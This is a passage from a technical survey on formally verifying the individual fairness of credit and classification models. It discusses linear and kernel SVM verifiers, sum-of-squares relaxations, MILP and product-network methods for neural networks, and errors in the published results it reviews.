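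The difficulty depends heavily on the metric. Under l_1, steepness is the largest single coefficient in absolute value, so each input can be handled separately. In the example, the positive weights on the first input add up to 3 and the negative ones to −4, while those on the second add up to 2 and −2. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 4, the largest absolute value. Froese and colleagues prove that this works for input-convex networks of any depth, with two linear programs per input. Under l_∞, their method needs 2ᵈ linear programs for d inputs, which is still feasible for a dozen inputs, where it needs 4,096. The thresholds that John and colleagues use amount to a weighted l_∞ metric, so this method could give a convex network a certified bound of L·ε with modest computation. The bound would be loose if the steepest region is small or contains no inputs that represent valid people.

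Developers can use this advantage only if they design the network to be convex. Froese and colleagues also show that checking whether a given network is convex is itself hard when it has two or more hidden layers.

### When exact checking is affordable

All these proofs concern the worst case. They construct networks from formulas or graphs and show that no fast algorithm can check all of them. They don't establish that networks trained by gradient descent, on loan records for example, are typically hard to check. Hard networks don't need unusual weights, since Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability stays NP-hard even when all weights and biases come from a set of just three values, one positive, one negative and zero. But how often training produces a hard network is an empirical question, to be answered by running a verifier on trained networks.

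The proofs concern how running time grows with network size, so exact checking can still be feasible for small networks. Sälzer and Lange note that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded. Two copies of a network with 10 hidden units have at most 2²⁰ activation patterns, so checking every pattern requires at most about a million linear programs, which a computer can solve easily.

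Accepting an approximate answer can also make the problem easier, at least for convex networks with one hidden layer. To approximate the longest total arrow, the method uses a set of directions that covers all possibilities reasonably densely. For each direction, it adds up the arrows that point at least partly that way, and it keeps the longest total. In the example with three arrows, the direction (−1, 0) selects the two arrows that give the true optimum. The number of directions grows like (1/a)ᵈ, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where a is the permitted relative error. With three inputs and a 10% error, this takes little computation. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, under standard assumptions, no deterministic method has a running time that keeps the number of inputs out of the exponent and also grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

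Having few inputs reduces the difficulty most for shallow networks, because most on/off patterns of the units then never occur. With 3 inputs and 32 units in one hidden layer, at most 5,489 of the 2³² patterns are possible. Two copies of the network then have at most about 30 million combinations instead of 2⁶⁴, so an exact brute-force check is realistic. With 12 inputs, the maximum rises to about 460 million patterns per copy and 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations. An exact verifier for a network of that size has to rule out most combinations in bulk, without solving a linear program for each.

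## Exact and relaxed proofs for linear and kernel models

John and colleagues built the first verifier for individual fairness. It handles linear models and support vector machines, which are simpler than neural networks. They had to decide how much exactness to give up for speed, a choice that also arises when verifying neural networks. Most of their method holds up, but one of their two main theorems does not.

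### The general algorithm

The verifier minimizes f(x) − f(x′) over all valid, similar pairs. The minimum equals −delta-max, so the model is fair exactly when the minimum is at least −δ.

Whole-number features complicate the search, and the algorithm can handle them in two ways. For features the user selects, it lists every combination of values that two similar people could have and solves a separate problem for each. If race has five codes and may differ freely, while occupation has seven and must match, there are 25 × 7 = 175 problems. Each further feature multiplies the count, so the algorithm may treat the other whole-number features as continuous, which allows impossible values such as a fractional number of children.

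For each problem, the algorithm computes a lower bound ℓ on the true minimum. If every ℓ is at least −δ, it returns "no bias". If some ℓ is lower, it looks for a valid pair whose difference equals ℓ. If it finds none, it returns "possible" bias, meaning undecided. Requiring the difference to equal ℓ is stricter than necessary, because any valid pair with a difference below −δ proves unfairness.

Relaxation can prevent a verifier from proving that a fair model is fair. For example, a scorecard gives 3 points for owning a home, 5 for a permanent job and 1 for having s = 1, and the bank approves everyone with at least 5 points. Without the point for s, an applicant has 0, 3, 5 or 8 points, so the extra point never changes a decision, and the scorecard has attribute-flip fairness. A verifier that enumerates the values of home and job can prove this. A verifier that relaxes them to the range from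 0 to 1 also considers an applicant with 0.5 for each, who has 4 points without the point for s and 5 with it, so s decides the outcome. That applicant is not valid, so the verifier has neither a proof nor an unfair pair.

### Linear models

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, each problem is a linear program, or a MILP if some features must be whole numbers. A MILP solver finds the exact minimum, so the verifier is sound and complete, although John and colleagues note that the solver can take exponential time in the worst case.

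In fact a linear score hardly needs a solver. The similarity rule has a separate threshold for each feature, so the problem splits into one trivial problem per feature, and

delta-max = Σ |wᵢ|·gᵢ

where gᵢ is the largest gap that the threshold and the permitted range allow on feature i. This is the sum that gave 0.13 for the first credit score. The verifier needs a solver only if other constraints link the features, for instance a rule that nobody has worked for more years than they have lived.

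Classifiers are harder to verify because the label depends only on the sign of the score g(x) = w·x + b. If neither score is zero, two people get the same label when g(x)·g(x′) is positive, so John and colleagues minimise this product. They describe its quadratic part as positive semidefinite, meaning it is never negative. The product would then be convex and its minimum easy to find.

The description is wrong because the product is not convex. With one feature, w = 1 and b = 0, the product is x·x′, which is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1), and its graph is a saddle. The product is non-convex for every nonzero w, because setting x′ = −x makes the quadratic part −(w·x)². A solver that relies on convexity could therefore stop at a local minimum and miss an unfair pair. Solvers for non-convex problems avoid this error but take longer.

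A linear classifier can be checked more simply. If the bank approves scores of 0 or more, an unfair pair consists of two valid, similar people with g(x) ≥ 0 and g(x′) < 0. The verifier can minimise g(x′) subject to g(x) ≥ 0 and the usual constraints, and check whether the minimum is negative. The objective and constraints are all linear, so if all features are continuous, this is a single linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. For the first credit score with a cut-off of 0.20, the minimum is −0.13, and one pair that reaches it has scores of 0.20 and 0.07.

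If the features are whole numbers, verifying even a linear classifier is intractable in the worst case. This follows from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target T. The list becomes a scorecard if each number is the points for one yes-or-no feature, s = 1 adds one point, and applicants are approved at T + 1 points. Flipping s then changes some applicant's decision exactly when some of the numbers add up to T. The check is easy for scorecards with small point values, because a program can list all the totals that applicants can reach.

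### Polynomial kernels and sums of squares

A support vector machine scores a new applicant by comparison with certain training examples, its support vectors. Each support vector xᵢ has a weight wᵢ and a label yᵢ of 1 or −1. A kernel K measures how closely the applicant matches xᵢ, and the score is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ·yᵢ·K(xᵢ, x)

usually plus a constant. The polynomial kernel is (a·xᵢ·x + b)ᵈ, so the whole score is a polynomial of degree d in the applicant's features. The difference p = f(x) − f(x′) is then a polynomial in twice as many variables, and in general it is not convex.

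John and colleagues bound it from below with sum-of-squares relaxations. A sum of squares of polynomials can never be negative. Write each constraint on the pair as hⱼ ≥ 0, and suppose that

p − ℓ = σ₀ + Σ σⱼ·hⱼ

where σ₀ and every σⱼ are sums of squares. For every valid, similar pair, the right-hand side is at least 0, so p is at least ℓ. The relaxation looks for the largest ℓ that permits such an identity.

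This search is tractable once the user limits the degree of the terms. *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies in Polynomial Optimization* (Laurent and Slot, 2024) explains that each sum of squares corresponds to a positive semidefinite matrix, so finding the best identity is a semidefinite program. Semidefinite programming extends linear programming to matrices, and under mild conditions solvers can efficiently reach any desired precision.

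Raising the degree limit allows more identities, so the bound can only improve. Suppose that the score is x², with x between −1 and 1, and that x must match exactly. Then p = x² − x′² is always 0 on valid pairs. With a limit of degree 2, the multipliers σⱼ can only be constants, and the best identity is

x² − x′² + 1 = x² + (1 − x′²)

which proves a bound of −1. With a limit of degree 4, squares can multiply the constraints x − x′ ≥ 0 and x′ − x ≥ 0, and the identity

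x² − x′² = ¼(x + x′ + 1)²·(x − x′) + ¼(x + x′ − 1)²·(x′ − x)

proves the exact bound of 0.

The drawback is that the matrices become large. For n variables and a degree limit of 2r, the main matrix has one row for each monomial of degree at most r. Comparing two people with 20 features each takes 40 variables, so the matrix has 861 rows at degree 4 and 12,341 at degree 6.

### How high the degree must go

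Nie and Schweighofer proved a limit on the degree needed for a given accuracy in 2007, though John and colleagues knew of none in 2020. The 2007 result is weak, because the guaranteed error shrinks only like a power of 1/log k, where 2k is the degree limit. *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, 2026) lists that result and gives a much sharper one, with computer-checked proofs. On a box, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/k⁴, and no better rate holds for all polynomials. Doubling a large degree limit therefore cuts the guaranteed error by a factor of about 16. The best earlier rate in Laurent and Slot's survey for this kind of relaxation on a box was 1/k.

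The 1/k⁴ rate also applies to many other bounded regions. The main condition is that constraints holding with equality at the same point have linearly independent gradients there. Similarity thresholds meet this condition if they are above zero and below the feature's full range. If a feature must match exactly, the verifier can use one variable for both people's values.

A verifier cannot use these results to decide when to stop. The error bound contains a constant that depends on the number of variables and the polynomial's degree, and the theorem gives no value for it. The error can also stay above zero at every degree. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues show this for (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²), which has a minimum of 0 on the square from −1 to 1. For every sufficiently high degree limit k, the relaxation's bound is below 0 by at least a fixed multiple of 1/k⁴.

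If delta-max is strictly below δ, a proof that the model is fair exists at some finite degree. If delta-max equals δ, raising the degree may never produce a proof. A score that ignores the protected attribute falls into the second case under a flip test with δ = 0, because its delta-max is also 0.

### Hardness from degree 2

John and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard for polynomials of degree 2 and above. The standard argument uses maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. Let each point i have a variable xᵢ between −1 and 1, and let

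q(x) = ¼ Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

with one term for each connection. If every variable is 1 or −1, q counts the connections between the two groups. Since q is convex, it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, and Laurent and Slot give this maximum as one of the standard formulas for the largest cut.

If q is a model's score and all pairs count as similar, delta-max is the size of the largest cut, because the smallest score is 0, when all variables are equal. A fast exact verifier for degree-2 scores would therefore solve maximum cut.

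The attribute-flip test is easier for a degree-2 score. If two people differ only in s, every term without s cancels, and for given values of s the difference in their scores is linear in the other features. A verifier can then find the extremes of that difference by setting each of those features to one end of its range. This no longer works at degree 3, because the difference can be quadratic. For example, if the score is s·q(x) with q quadratic, flipping s changes the score by q(x).

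The test on labels is hard even at degree 2. If a model approves when q(x) + s is at least c + 1, for a whole number c, then flipping s changes the decision when q(x) is at least c and below c + 1. Because q varies continuously from 0 to the size of the largest cut, such an x exists exactly when the largest cut has at least c connections.

### Gaussian kernels

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), a bell-shaped bump centred on a support vector. The score adds the bumps at the positive support vectors and subtracts those at the negative ones. John and colleagues claim a polynomial-time algorithm for these models. According to their theorem, it returns either an unfair pair or a valid lower bound showing that no pair's scores differ by more than a margin they set to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

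Suppose x′ scores above 10⁻⁸ and x scores below −10⁻⁸. Some positive support vector must then contribute noticeably to the score of x′, so x′ cannot be far from it. Likewise, x must be near some negative support vector. The algorithm therefore goes through every pair of one positive and one negative support vector and searches only in boxes around the two.

Within the boxes, f(x) − f(x′) is still hard to minimise, so the algorithm minimises a convex substitute, a weighted sum of the squared distances from x′ to all positive support vectors and from x to all negative ones. It returns the resulting pair if the two labels clearly differ. If no combination produces such a pair, it reports the smallest score difference among the pairs it computed as a lower bound for all valid pairs.

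This last step is a mistake. The value at any one pair is an upper bound on the true minimum, and minimising the substitute does not minimise the real difference.

The algorithm fails on a small example. Let a be years of experience, from 0 to 3, and let s be 0 or 1. With γ = 1, put positive support vectors at (a, s) = (0, 1) and (3, 0) and negative ones at (0, 0) and (3, 1), all with weight 1. An applicant with a = 0 scores 0.63 with s = 1 and −0.63 with s = 0, so flipping s changes the decision. But the two people compared must have the same a, and the substitute is smallest at the average, a = 1.5, where the four kernel terms cancel and both scores are 0. The algorithm gets this result for every combination of support vectors, so it returns "no bias", although the true minimum difference is −1.26.

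The boxes can also exclude unfair pairs, because the argument puts each person near one support vector but the algorithm requires both people to lie in both boxes. An "unfair" answer is still reliable, since anyone can check it by running the model on the pair.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) computes sound bounds for RBF models by replacing each number in the calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. For applicants in the example with s = 1 and a between 0 and 0.1, the squared distance to (0, 1) is between 0 and 0.01, so the bump centred there contributes between 0.99 and 1. Adding the ranges for all four bumps gives a score between 0.62 and 0.64. The same calculation for s = 0 gives a score between −0.64 and −0.62. This proves that flipping s changes the decision for every applicant with a between 0 and 0.1.

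Ranges become too wide when the same feature appears several times. If x lies between −1 and 1, subtracting its range from itself gives −2 to 2, although x − x is always 0. In *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, Pal, Ranzato and colleagues reduce this error by recording how much each feature contributes to a range. They use the method to certify individual fairness locally, around single people in a test set.

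### Results on four datasets

John and colleagues tested 24 models with the attribute-flip test. The protected attribute was a combined code for sex and marital status in the German Credit data, race in Adult, ethnicity in a fraud-detection dataset, and gender and ethnicity in a textbook credit dataset. For each dataset and model type, they trained one model normally and one after "masking", or setting the protected attribute to 0 throughout the training data. The polynomial models had degree 2. The table gives the reported verdicts and running times.

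| Dataset (features) | Training | Linear | Polynomial | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (20) | normal | unfair pair, 226 s | no bias, 78 min | unfair pair, 9.5 s |
| German Credit (20) | masked | no bias, 229 s | no bias, 77 min | no bias, 28 min |
| Adult (8) | normal | unfair pair, 47 s | possible, 10 s | unfair pair, 115 s |
| Adult (8) | masked | no bias, 49 s | possible, 11 s | unfair pair, 547 s |
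| Fraud detection (9) | normal | unfair pair, 0.16 s | possible, 18 s | unfair pair, 16 s |
| Fraud detection (9) | masked | no bias, 0.10 s | possible, 17 s | unfair pair, 33 s |
| Textbook credit (10) | normal | unfair pair, 107 s | no bias, 34 s | unfair pair, 9.2 s |
| Textbook credit (10) | masked | no bias, 79 s | no bias, 32 s | no bias, 389 s |

The linear results are the most convincing. Every normally trained model produced an unfair pair, including the Adult pair in which changing a man's race from "White" to "Other" flips the income prediction. Every masked model passed, but a masked linear model gives the protected attribute a weight of zero, so it was already known to be fair. The experiment confirms that the verifier gets known answers right, but it includes no linear model that was shown to be fair without this being known in advance.

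The running times for linear models depend on more than the number of features. Fraud detection and textbook credit have nearly the same number of features, but one took a fraction of a second and the other more than a minute. Enumeration probably explains much of the difference.

The verifier returned "possible" for four of the eight polynomial models, two of which were masked. In a masked polynomial model, every support vector has a 0 for the protected attribute. The kernel multiplies the applicant's value by that 0, so the attribute has no effect on the score. Both masked models were therefore fair by construction, but the verifier could not prove it. The degree limit may have been too low, or rounding error may have caused the failure. John and colleagues note that semidefinite solvers leave a small error. The stated rule for "no bias" requires a lower bound of at least 0, so a computed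 bound of −10⁻⁹ would fail.

The "no bias" verdicts for the two normally trained polynomial models are odd for the same reason. Under the stated rule, they would mean that the protected attribute has exactly zero effect on the score, which ordinary training almost never produces. The experiments probably used a small tolerance or tested the labels in some way.

Sum-of-squares relaxations scale badly with the number of features, as John and colleagues acknowledge and the 78 minutes for German Credit show. The relaxation was also unnecessary for this test if the aim was to bound the score difference. With a degree-2 kernel and all other features matched, that difference is linear in those features once the protected values are fixed, so simple arithmetic gives the exact answer.

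Masking works differently for RBF models, which explains how two masked models could still produce unfair pairs. If the applicant's protected attribute is p and every support vector has a 0 there, each bump shrinks by the same factor, exp(−γp²). The constant that support vector machines usually add to the score does not shrink, so changing p changes the size of the bumps relative to the constant and can change the label. A developer who masks the attribute in training must also mask it at prediction time.

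The two "no bias" verdicts for RBF models depend on the faulty lower bound, so they are not proofs of fairness. One of those models, for the textbook credit data, fitted its training data perfectly but classified only 56% of the test cases correctly.

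## Global bounds for neural networks by mixed-integer programming

Delta-max is a simple sum for a linear score, but for a neural network it depends on which units are on for each of the two people, and a proof has to cover every pair. Benussi and colleagues compute a certified bound on delta-max, while *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) checks whether any two similar people get different labels. Both methods give a solver two copies of the network, and both can take exponential time in the worst case because exact checking is coNP-complete.

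### Two copies in one program

The weighted sums inside a network are linear, so they fit into a MILP unchanged. Benussi and colleagues include them twice, once for each person, and maximise the difference between the two outputs. Only the activation functions and, for most metrics, the similarity condition are non-linear.

The mixed-integer linear program (MILP) encodes every activation function in the same way. For each unit, the method first computes a range that contains the unit's weighted sum z for every input. It divides this range at M grid points, placed so that the function is either convex or concave on each piece. The straight line between the ends of a piece then lies on one side of the curve, and the tangent at the midpoint lies on the other. For example, the sigmoid is concave between z = 0 and z = 2, so the straight line lies below it and the tangent above. At z = 1 the sigmoid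 is 0.731 and the straight line is 0.690. At z = 0 the sigmoid is 0.5 and the tangent is 0.534. In the MILP, the unit's output can take any value between the two lines. Integer variables select the piece that contains z, and continuous variables fix its position within the piece. Each unit adds 2M variables to the program.

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the encoding is exact if one of the grid points is at zero. For the sigmoid, the gap between the lines shrinks as M grows. Benussi and colleagues use M = 32 and put the largest error at about 10⁻⁵, which looks too low. If 32 equal pieces cover the range from −5 to 5, the line from z = 1.25 to z = 1.5625 misses the curve by 0.0012 at its midpoint. Even the best placement of 32 lines leaves an error of about 0.0005. The proof does not depend on this figure, because the true output lies between the lines for every M. A larger error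 only loosens the certified bound, and for a ReLU network with a single sigmoid at the output, it does so by a few thousandths over that range.

A verifier that checks only labels can drop the output sigmoid, but one that bounds the difference between two probabilities has to include it, because the same gap in scores can produce different gaps in probability. Scores of 0 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, a gap of 0.23, while scores of 4 and 5 correspond to 0.982 and 0.993, a gap of 0.01.

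The ranges for z also make a global proof take more computation than a local one. Around one fixed applicant, a verifier can often show that a unit stays on, or stays off, for every small change to the input, so it needs no integer variable for that unit. Across all possible applicants, far fewer units always stay on or always stay off, so more of them need integer variables.

### A box in place of an ellipsoid

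Encoding a weighted l_∞ similarity metric takes only one or two linear inequalities per feature and needs no approximation. For an embedding metric, Benussi and colleagues add the embedding network to the MILP in the same way as the model itself.

The Mahalanobis metric is harder because it contains squares. If two people are within epsilon of each other, the vector of differences between them lies in an ellipsoid. The method rotates the features to line up with the axes of this ellipsoid and then replaces it with the smallest box that contains it:

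−ε/√λᵢ ≤ zᵢ′ − zᵢ″ ≤ ε/√λᵢ

Here z′ and z″ are the two people's rotated features, and λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the metric's matrix S along axis i. If λᵢ is zero, differences along axis i don't affect the distance, so the box is unbounded in that direction.

Every similar pair satisfies these inequalities, so the certified bound cannot be too low, but it can be too high because the corners of the box lie outside the ellipsoid. In two dimensions, if S is the identity matrix and epsilon is 0.1, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 0.1 and the box is a square whose corners are 0.141 from the centre, so the MILP also compares people up to 0.141 apart.

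The excess grows with the number of features, because in k dimensions the corners are √k times as far out as they should be. The Adult data has 40 features after preprocessing, so the factor could reach about 6, although the permitted ranges of the features exclude many corners. The orientation of the box is also partly arbitrary. The matrices that Benussi and colleagues learn from data have only the eigenvalues 0 and 1, so many rotations are equally correct, and each gives a valid box and possibly a different bound.

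The complete program contains a misprint. The limits of the box have ε² where the derivation and the proof have ε. With ε = 0.1, anyone who implements the printed version would get a box ten times too narrow in every direction. It would leave out some similar pairs, so the computed value could be below delta-max and therefore not a valid bound.

### Branch and bound

Solvers usually handle integer variables by branch and bound. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which turns the MILP into a linear program. The optimum of this relaxation is an upper bound on the MILP's maximum. To tighten the bound, the solver picks an integer variable, splits the problem into cases according to its value, and solves a new relaxation for each case.

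The lopsided V from the discussion of convex networks, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), is small enough to follow by hand. Let x and y be two inputs between −1 and 1 that may differ by at most 0.5, so that delta-max is 1. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum z runs from l to u, the usual relaxation allows any output h in the triangle

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

All the units here have l = −1 and u = 1, so at z = 0 the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although a real unit would output 0. Maximising f(x) − f(y) under this relaxation gives 1.75, at x = −0.5 and y = 0.

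The solver then splits on the sign of x, which fixes whether each of the two units that process x is on or off. The new relaxation gives a bound of 0.5 for x ≥ 0 and 1 for x ≤ 0. The outputs for the pair x = −0.5, y = 0 differ by exactly 1, so the solver discards the case x ≥ 0 without splitting it further. It has found the exact answer after one split, whereas trying every on/off pattern of the four units would have taken up to 16 linear programs.

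At any moment, the optimum is at most the largest bound among the cases still open, or the best solution found so far if that is higher. This upper bound is a correct certificate even if the user stops the solver early, which is why Benussi and colleagues call their method "anytime". In the example, the certificate is 1.75 at the start and 1 after the split.

### Reading the solver's output

When the solver finishes, it returns the optimum of the MILP and a pair of inputs that attains it. The main theorem, as printed, defines the certified bound as the difference between the real network's outputs on that pair. This is wrong whenever the encoding is not exact. Suppose that pair A has a true difference of 0.10 and the MILP permits 0.14, while pair B has a true difference of 0.12 and the MILP permits 0.13. The solver returns pair A with an optimum of 0.14. The printed formula would then certify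 the network at 0.10, although the outputs for pair B differ by 0.12. The proof in the appendix supports the correct statement that the optimum itself, 0.14, is at least delta-max. If the solver stops early, its current upper bound should be used instead.

An auditor also has to check the returned pair before calling it unfair, by computing the true distance between the two people and running both through the network. The pair may lie in a corner of the box, so that the two people are not similar under the real metric, and the real network may treat them more alike than the MILP permits. If they are valid and similar, the difference between their network outputs is a lower bound on delta-max. The solver also reports a lower bound, but on the optimum of the MILP. That optimum can be higher than delta-max, so the solver's lower bound can be too, and it does not prove that the network is unfair.

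### Bounds for trained networks

Benussi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: Adult, German Credit, Crime (violent crime rates), and a set of 30,000 credit customers that records payment defaults. They removed the sensitive features before training. The networks had 1 to 4 layers with 8 to 64 units each, and epsilon ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. They limited the solver to 180 seconds per network.

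With epsilon at 0.25, the certified bounds could exceed 0.5. Benussi and colleagues conclude that similar people would then end up in different classes under the standard cut-off of 0.5. Two probabilities that differ by more than 0.5 must fall on opposite sides of that cut-off, but a bound above 0.5 does not establish that any two similar people's probabilities differ that much, and they report no actual pairs.

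How likely the bound is to reflect a real difference depends on the metric. For a small ReLU network under the weighted l_∞ metric, the program encodes both the hidden units and the similarity condition exactly, so the bound is almost equal to delta-max if the solver finished. Under the Mahalanobis metric, part of the bound may come from the corners of the box. But even a tight bound would not necessarily be evidence of discrimination. If every numerical feature runs from 0 to 1, an l_∞ epsilon of 0.25 lets two people differ by a quarter of the range on all of them at once. For ages from 17 to 90, that is about 18 years, and a lender might reasonably treat two such people differently.

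Benussi and colleagues write that the bound exceeds 0.5 for every model at an epsilon of 0.25, which is hard to reconcile with their appendix. With the Mahalanobis metric and an epsilon of 0.2, the average bounds there are 0.848 for Adult, 0.230 for the payment-default data and 0.090 for German Credit. For the claim to hold, the German Credit average would have to rise more than fivefold as epsilon increases from 0.2 to 0.25.

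Low bounds are stronger evidence than high ones, because any error in the method pushes the bound up. An average of 0.090 means that, in a typical German Credit network, no two people within 0.2 of each other get probabilities that differ by much more than nine percentage points. The bounds are proven for all possible applicants. The networks were not very good at their task, though, and a network that barely distinguishes between people has little opportunity to treat similar people differently. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on good and bad risks, was 0.623, where guessing gives 0.5.

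The bounds also tended to fall as the networks got deeper. Benussi and colleagues find this surprising, because larger networks are generally less robust to adversarial changes. They suggest that a deep network depends less on the exact value of any single feature and more on combinations of features. Deeper networks are harder for the solver, so the time limit should push their bounds up, and the lower bounds therefore probably reflect a smaller delta-max. But the deeper networks may have learned less and given flatter outputs, which is hard to check because the paper reports accuracies only for networks with at most two hidden layers. Small differences may also be due to chance, since retraining a network with one layer of 8 units from different random starting weights gave bounds with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05.

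Benussi and colleagues varied the time limit for five architectures on each dataset to see whether 180 seconds was enough. The bounds improved most in the first 200 seconds and then seemed to settle. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an upper bound can also stop improving when the solver is stuck. The gap between the solver's upper and lower bounds would distinguish the two cases.

### Product networks

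Khedr and Shoukry start from an idea in software verification. Most verification tools check claims about a single run of a program, such as "the output is never negative", but fairness is a claim about two runs, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty. The standard way to check such a claim is to build a new program that contains two copies of the old one, so that a claim about pairs of runs of the old program becomes a claim about single runs of the new one.

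For a neural network, the result is a product network. Its input is the list of one person's features followed by the other's, and each layer's weight matrix holds two copies of the original matrix W with zeros elsewhere:

[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W ]

The zeros keep the two halves from interacting until a final step compares their decisions. An ordinary verifier can then search for a single input to the product network that satisfies the similarity condition and produces two different decisions. If it proves that no such input exists, the original network is fair.

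Khedr and Shoukry describe the last step as computing |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the 0-or-1 decision, and they note that ReLU units can compute an absolute value. ReLU units cannot compute h itself, because it jumps from 0 to 1, but a verifier can instead require one score to be above the cut-off and the other below it, and both conditions are linear. A more serious error for anyone copying the formulas is that the set of counterexamples requires each pair of features to differ by strictly less than its threshold. If a feature must match exactly, its threshold is 0 and no difference is less than 0, so the set is empty and every network would pass. The definition of similarity correctly uses "less than or equal to".

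Their verifier is PeregriNN, an existing tool for ReLU networks. It starts from the same triangular relaxation as the example above. If the relaxed problem has no solution, there is no unfair pair. Otherwise the tool refines the relaxation until it either rules out every unfair pair or finds a genuine one. It can be sound and complete because the question is about labels, so the output sigmoid can be ignored, and the rest of a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

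Simply placing two copies of the network side by side gives a relaxation that loses information about how similar the two people are. For example, if a hidden unit's weighted sum can range from −5 to 5 and is 0 for two identical people, the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to 2.5 for one copy and 0 for the other, although the true outputs are equal. The solver must split on the unit to remove this false difference. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) addresses this problem in a MILP for global robustness by adding constraints that link the two copies layer by layer. Such constraints can use the fact that a ReLU unit never increases the difference between its inputs, so if the two weighted sums differ by 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

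### The certified share

Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into partitions, one for each combination of categorical values, and run the verifier on each separately. Each check then involves only a few free inputs, mostly numerical ones such as age and working hours. They report the percentage of partitions that contain no counterexample.

The networks had two hidden layers of 20 units, or 30 for German Credit. The table shows results for networks with ordinary training, under an attribute-flip test and a version that also lets numerical features differ slightly.

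| Dataset | Test accuracy | Partitions fair, flip test | Partitions fair, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 1.77% | 6.40% |
| German Credit | 75.30% | 14.81% | 8.64% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 47.22% | 11.14% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 34.16% | 6.87% |

Because the verifier is complete, the flip-test figures reflect real unfairness. About 98% of the Adult partitions contain at least one possible person whose predicted income class changes when only the sensitive attribute changes.

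The figures with tolerance are much less informative, for the same reason as with Biswas and Rajan's age tolerance. When every numerical feature has a tolerance and can vary freely, a partition passes only if the network gives everyone in it the same decision. A classifier that makes any use of numerical features will fail in some partitions, whether or not it discriminates.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a definition that avoids most of this difficulty. Two similar inputs must get the same label only if the network's confidence on one of them is above a set threshold. Borderline cases no longer count as violations, but the property still covers every pair in the input space.

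In the Adult row, the percentage rises from 1.77% in the flip test to 6.40% in the version with tolerance. It should never be higher with tolerance, because that version covers every pair in the flip test and more. The two Adult tests may have used different sensitive attributes or different partitions.

Khedr and Shoukry also compared global checks with local ones, on Adult networks that they had trained to be fair around the training data. With a tolerance of 0.03, the verifier found no unfair pair near any person in the training data, so the local score was 100%. The global score, the share of partitions without counterexamples, was only 65.98%. For another network, with a tolerance of 0.07, the local score was again 100% and the global score was 57.39%. Part of the gap comes from the decision boundary, which is unavoidable, but the results confirm that a network with a perfect local score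 can still have unfair pairs elsewhere.

A certified share gives every partition the same weight. A combination of job, education and marital status that describes thousands of people counts as much as one that describes nobody, and a partition with a single unfair pair counts as much as one where nearly everyone is affected. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, instead measure the extent of the unfairness. For each value of the protected attribute, their method splits the input space of a ReLU network into polytopes, regions with flat sides, in which everyone gets the same label. It then computes the volume of the region where the two labels disagree. A second measure weights this region by how common such people are, to estimate the proportion of people whose decision would change if only their race, for example,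 were different.

Such a number is easier to interpret than a worst-case bound or a count of partitions, but computing it takes a lot of computation. The method runs every combination of categorical values through the network, and 11 features with 10 options each already produce 10¹¹ combinations. The weighted measure also divides each continuous feature into bins, so 11 continuous features with 10 bins each produce just as many. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues found that the unweighted volume is a reasonable substitute when nobody knows how common different people are, since both measures picked the same model as the fairest in 11 of 16 trials. The number of partitions in Khedr and Shoukry's method grows in the same way, which they acknowledge can become a bottleneck.

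### How large a network?

Researchers disagree about how large a network global methods can handle. Benussi and colleagues report non-trivial bounds on the Crime data, after three minutes of computation, for networks with two hidden layers of up to 2,048 units each. Matthew Wicker, a co-author of that paper, wrote with other colleagues in 2023 that global certification scales only to networks with a few dozen hidden units. Kim and colleagues also say that existing techniques tend to lose speed or accuracy as networks and their inputs grow.

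Both claims can be true, because a valid bound is easy to produce. Interval arithmetic bounds the output of a network of almost any size within seconds. Getting a bound close to delta-max is difficult, and there is only weak evidence that the bounds for the large networks are close. Two copies of the largest network contain 8,192 hidden units, and their weights alone put almost nine million coefficients into the linear program. A solver can probably make very few splits, if any, in a program of that size in three minutes.

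The bounds rose with network size, and Benussi and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the larger problems were further from solved when time ran out. If so, the bounds for the largest networks are loose by an unknown amount. A bound counts as "non-trivial" if it rules out some of the differences that the range of outputs would allow, which is a low standard. The experiment used only one dataset, and the plot's caption refers to "hundreds of neurons", while the text refers to thousands.

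Khedr and Shoukry argue that their approach scales far better than a MILP, but their main example compares training times. Benussi and colleagues needed nine hours to train a network with a single layer of 100 units, while Khedr and Shoukry needed less than 20 minutes for much larger ones. Benussi and colleagues spent those nine hours repeatedly solving a separate MILP for each training example, so the figure is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify a finished network. The networks in Khedr and Shoukry's table of certified shares have 40 or 60 hidden units, so their results for complete answers fit Wicker's "few dozen" well.

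Searching for valid pairs of similar people whose outputs differ widely could show how tight the large-network bounds are. Suppose the certified bound is 0.60. If the search finds a pair whose outputs differ by 0.55, the bound is nearly tight and the unfairness is real. If the largest difference it finds is 0.05, delta-max could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.60, and only more solver time or a better relaxation would lower the upper bound.

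## Proofs that divide the input space into regions

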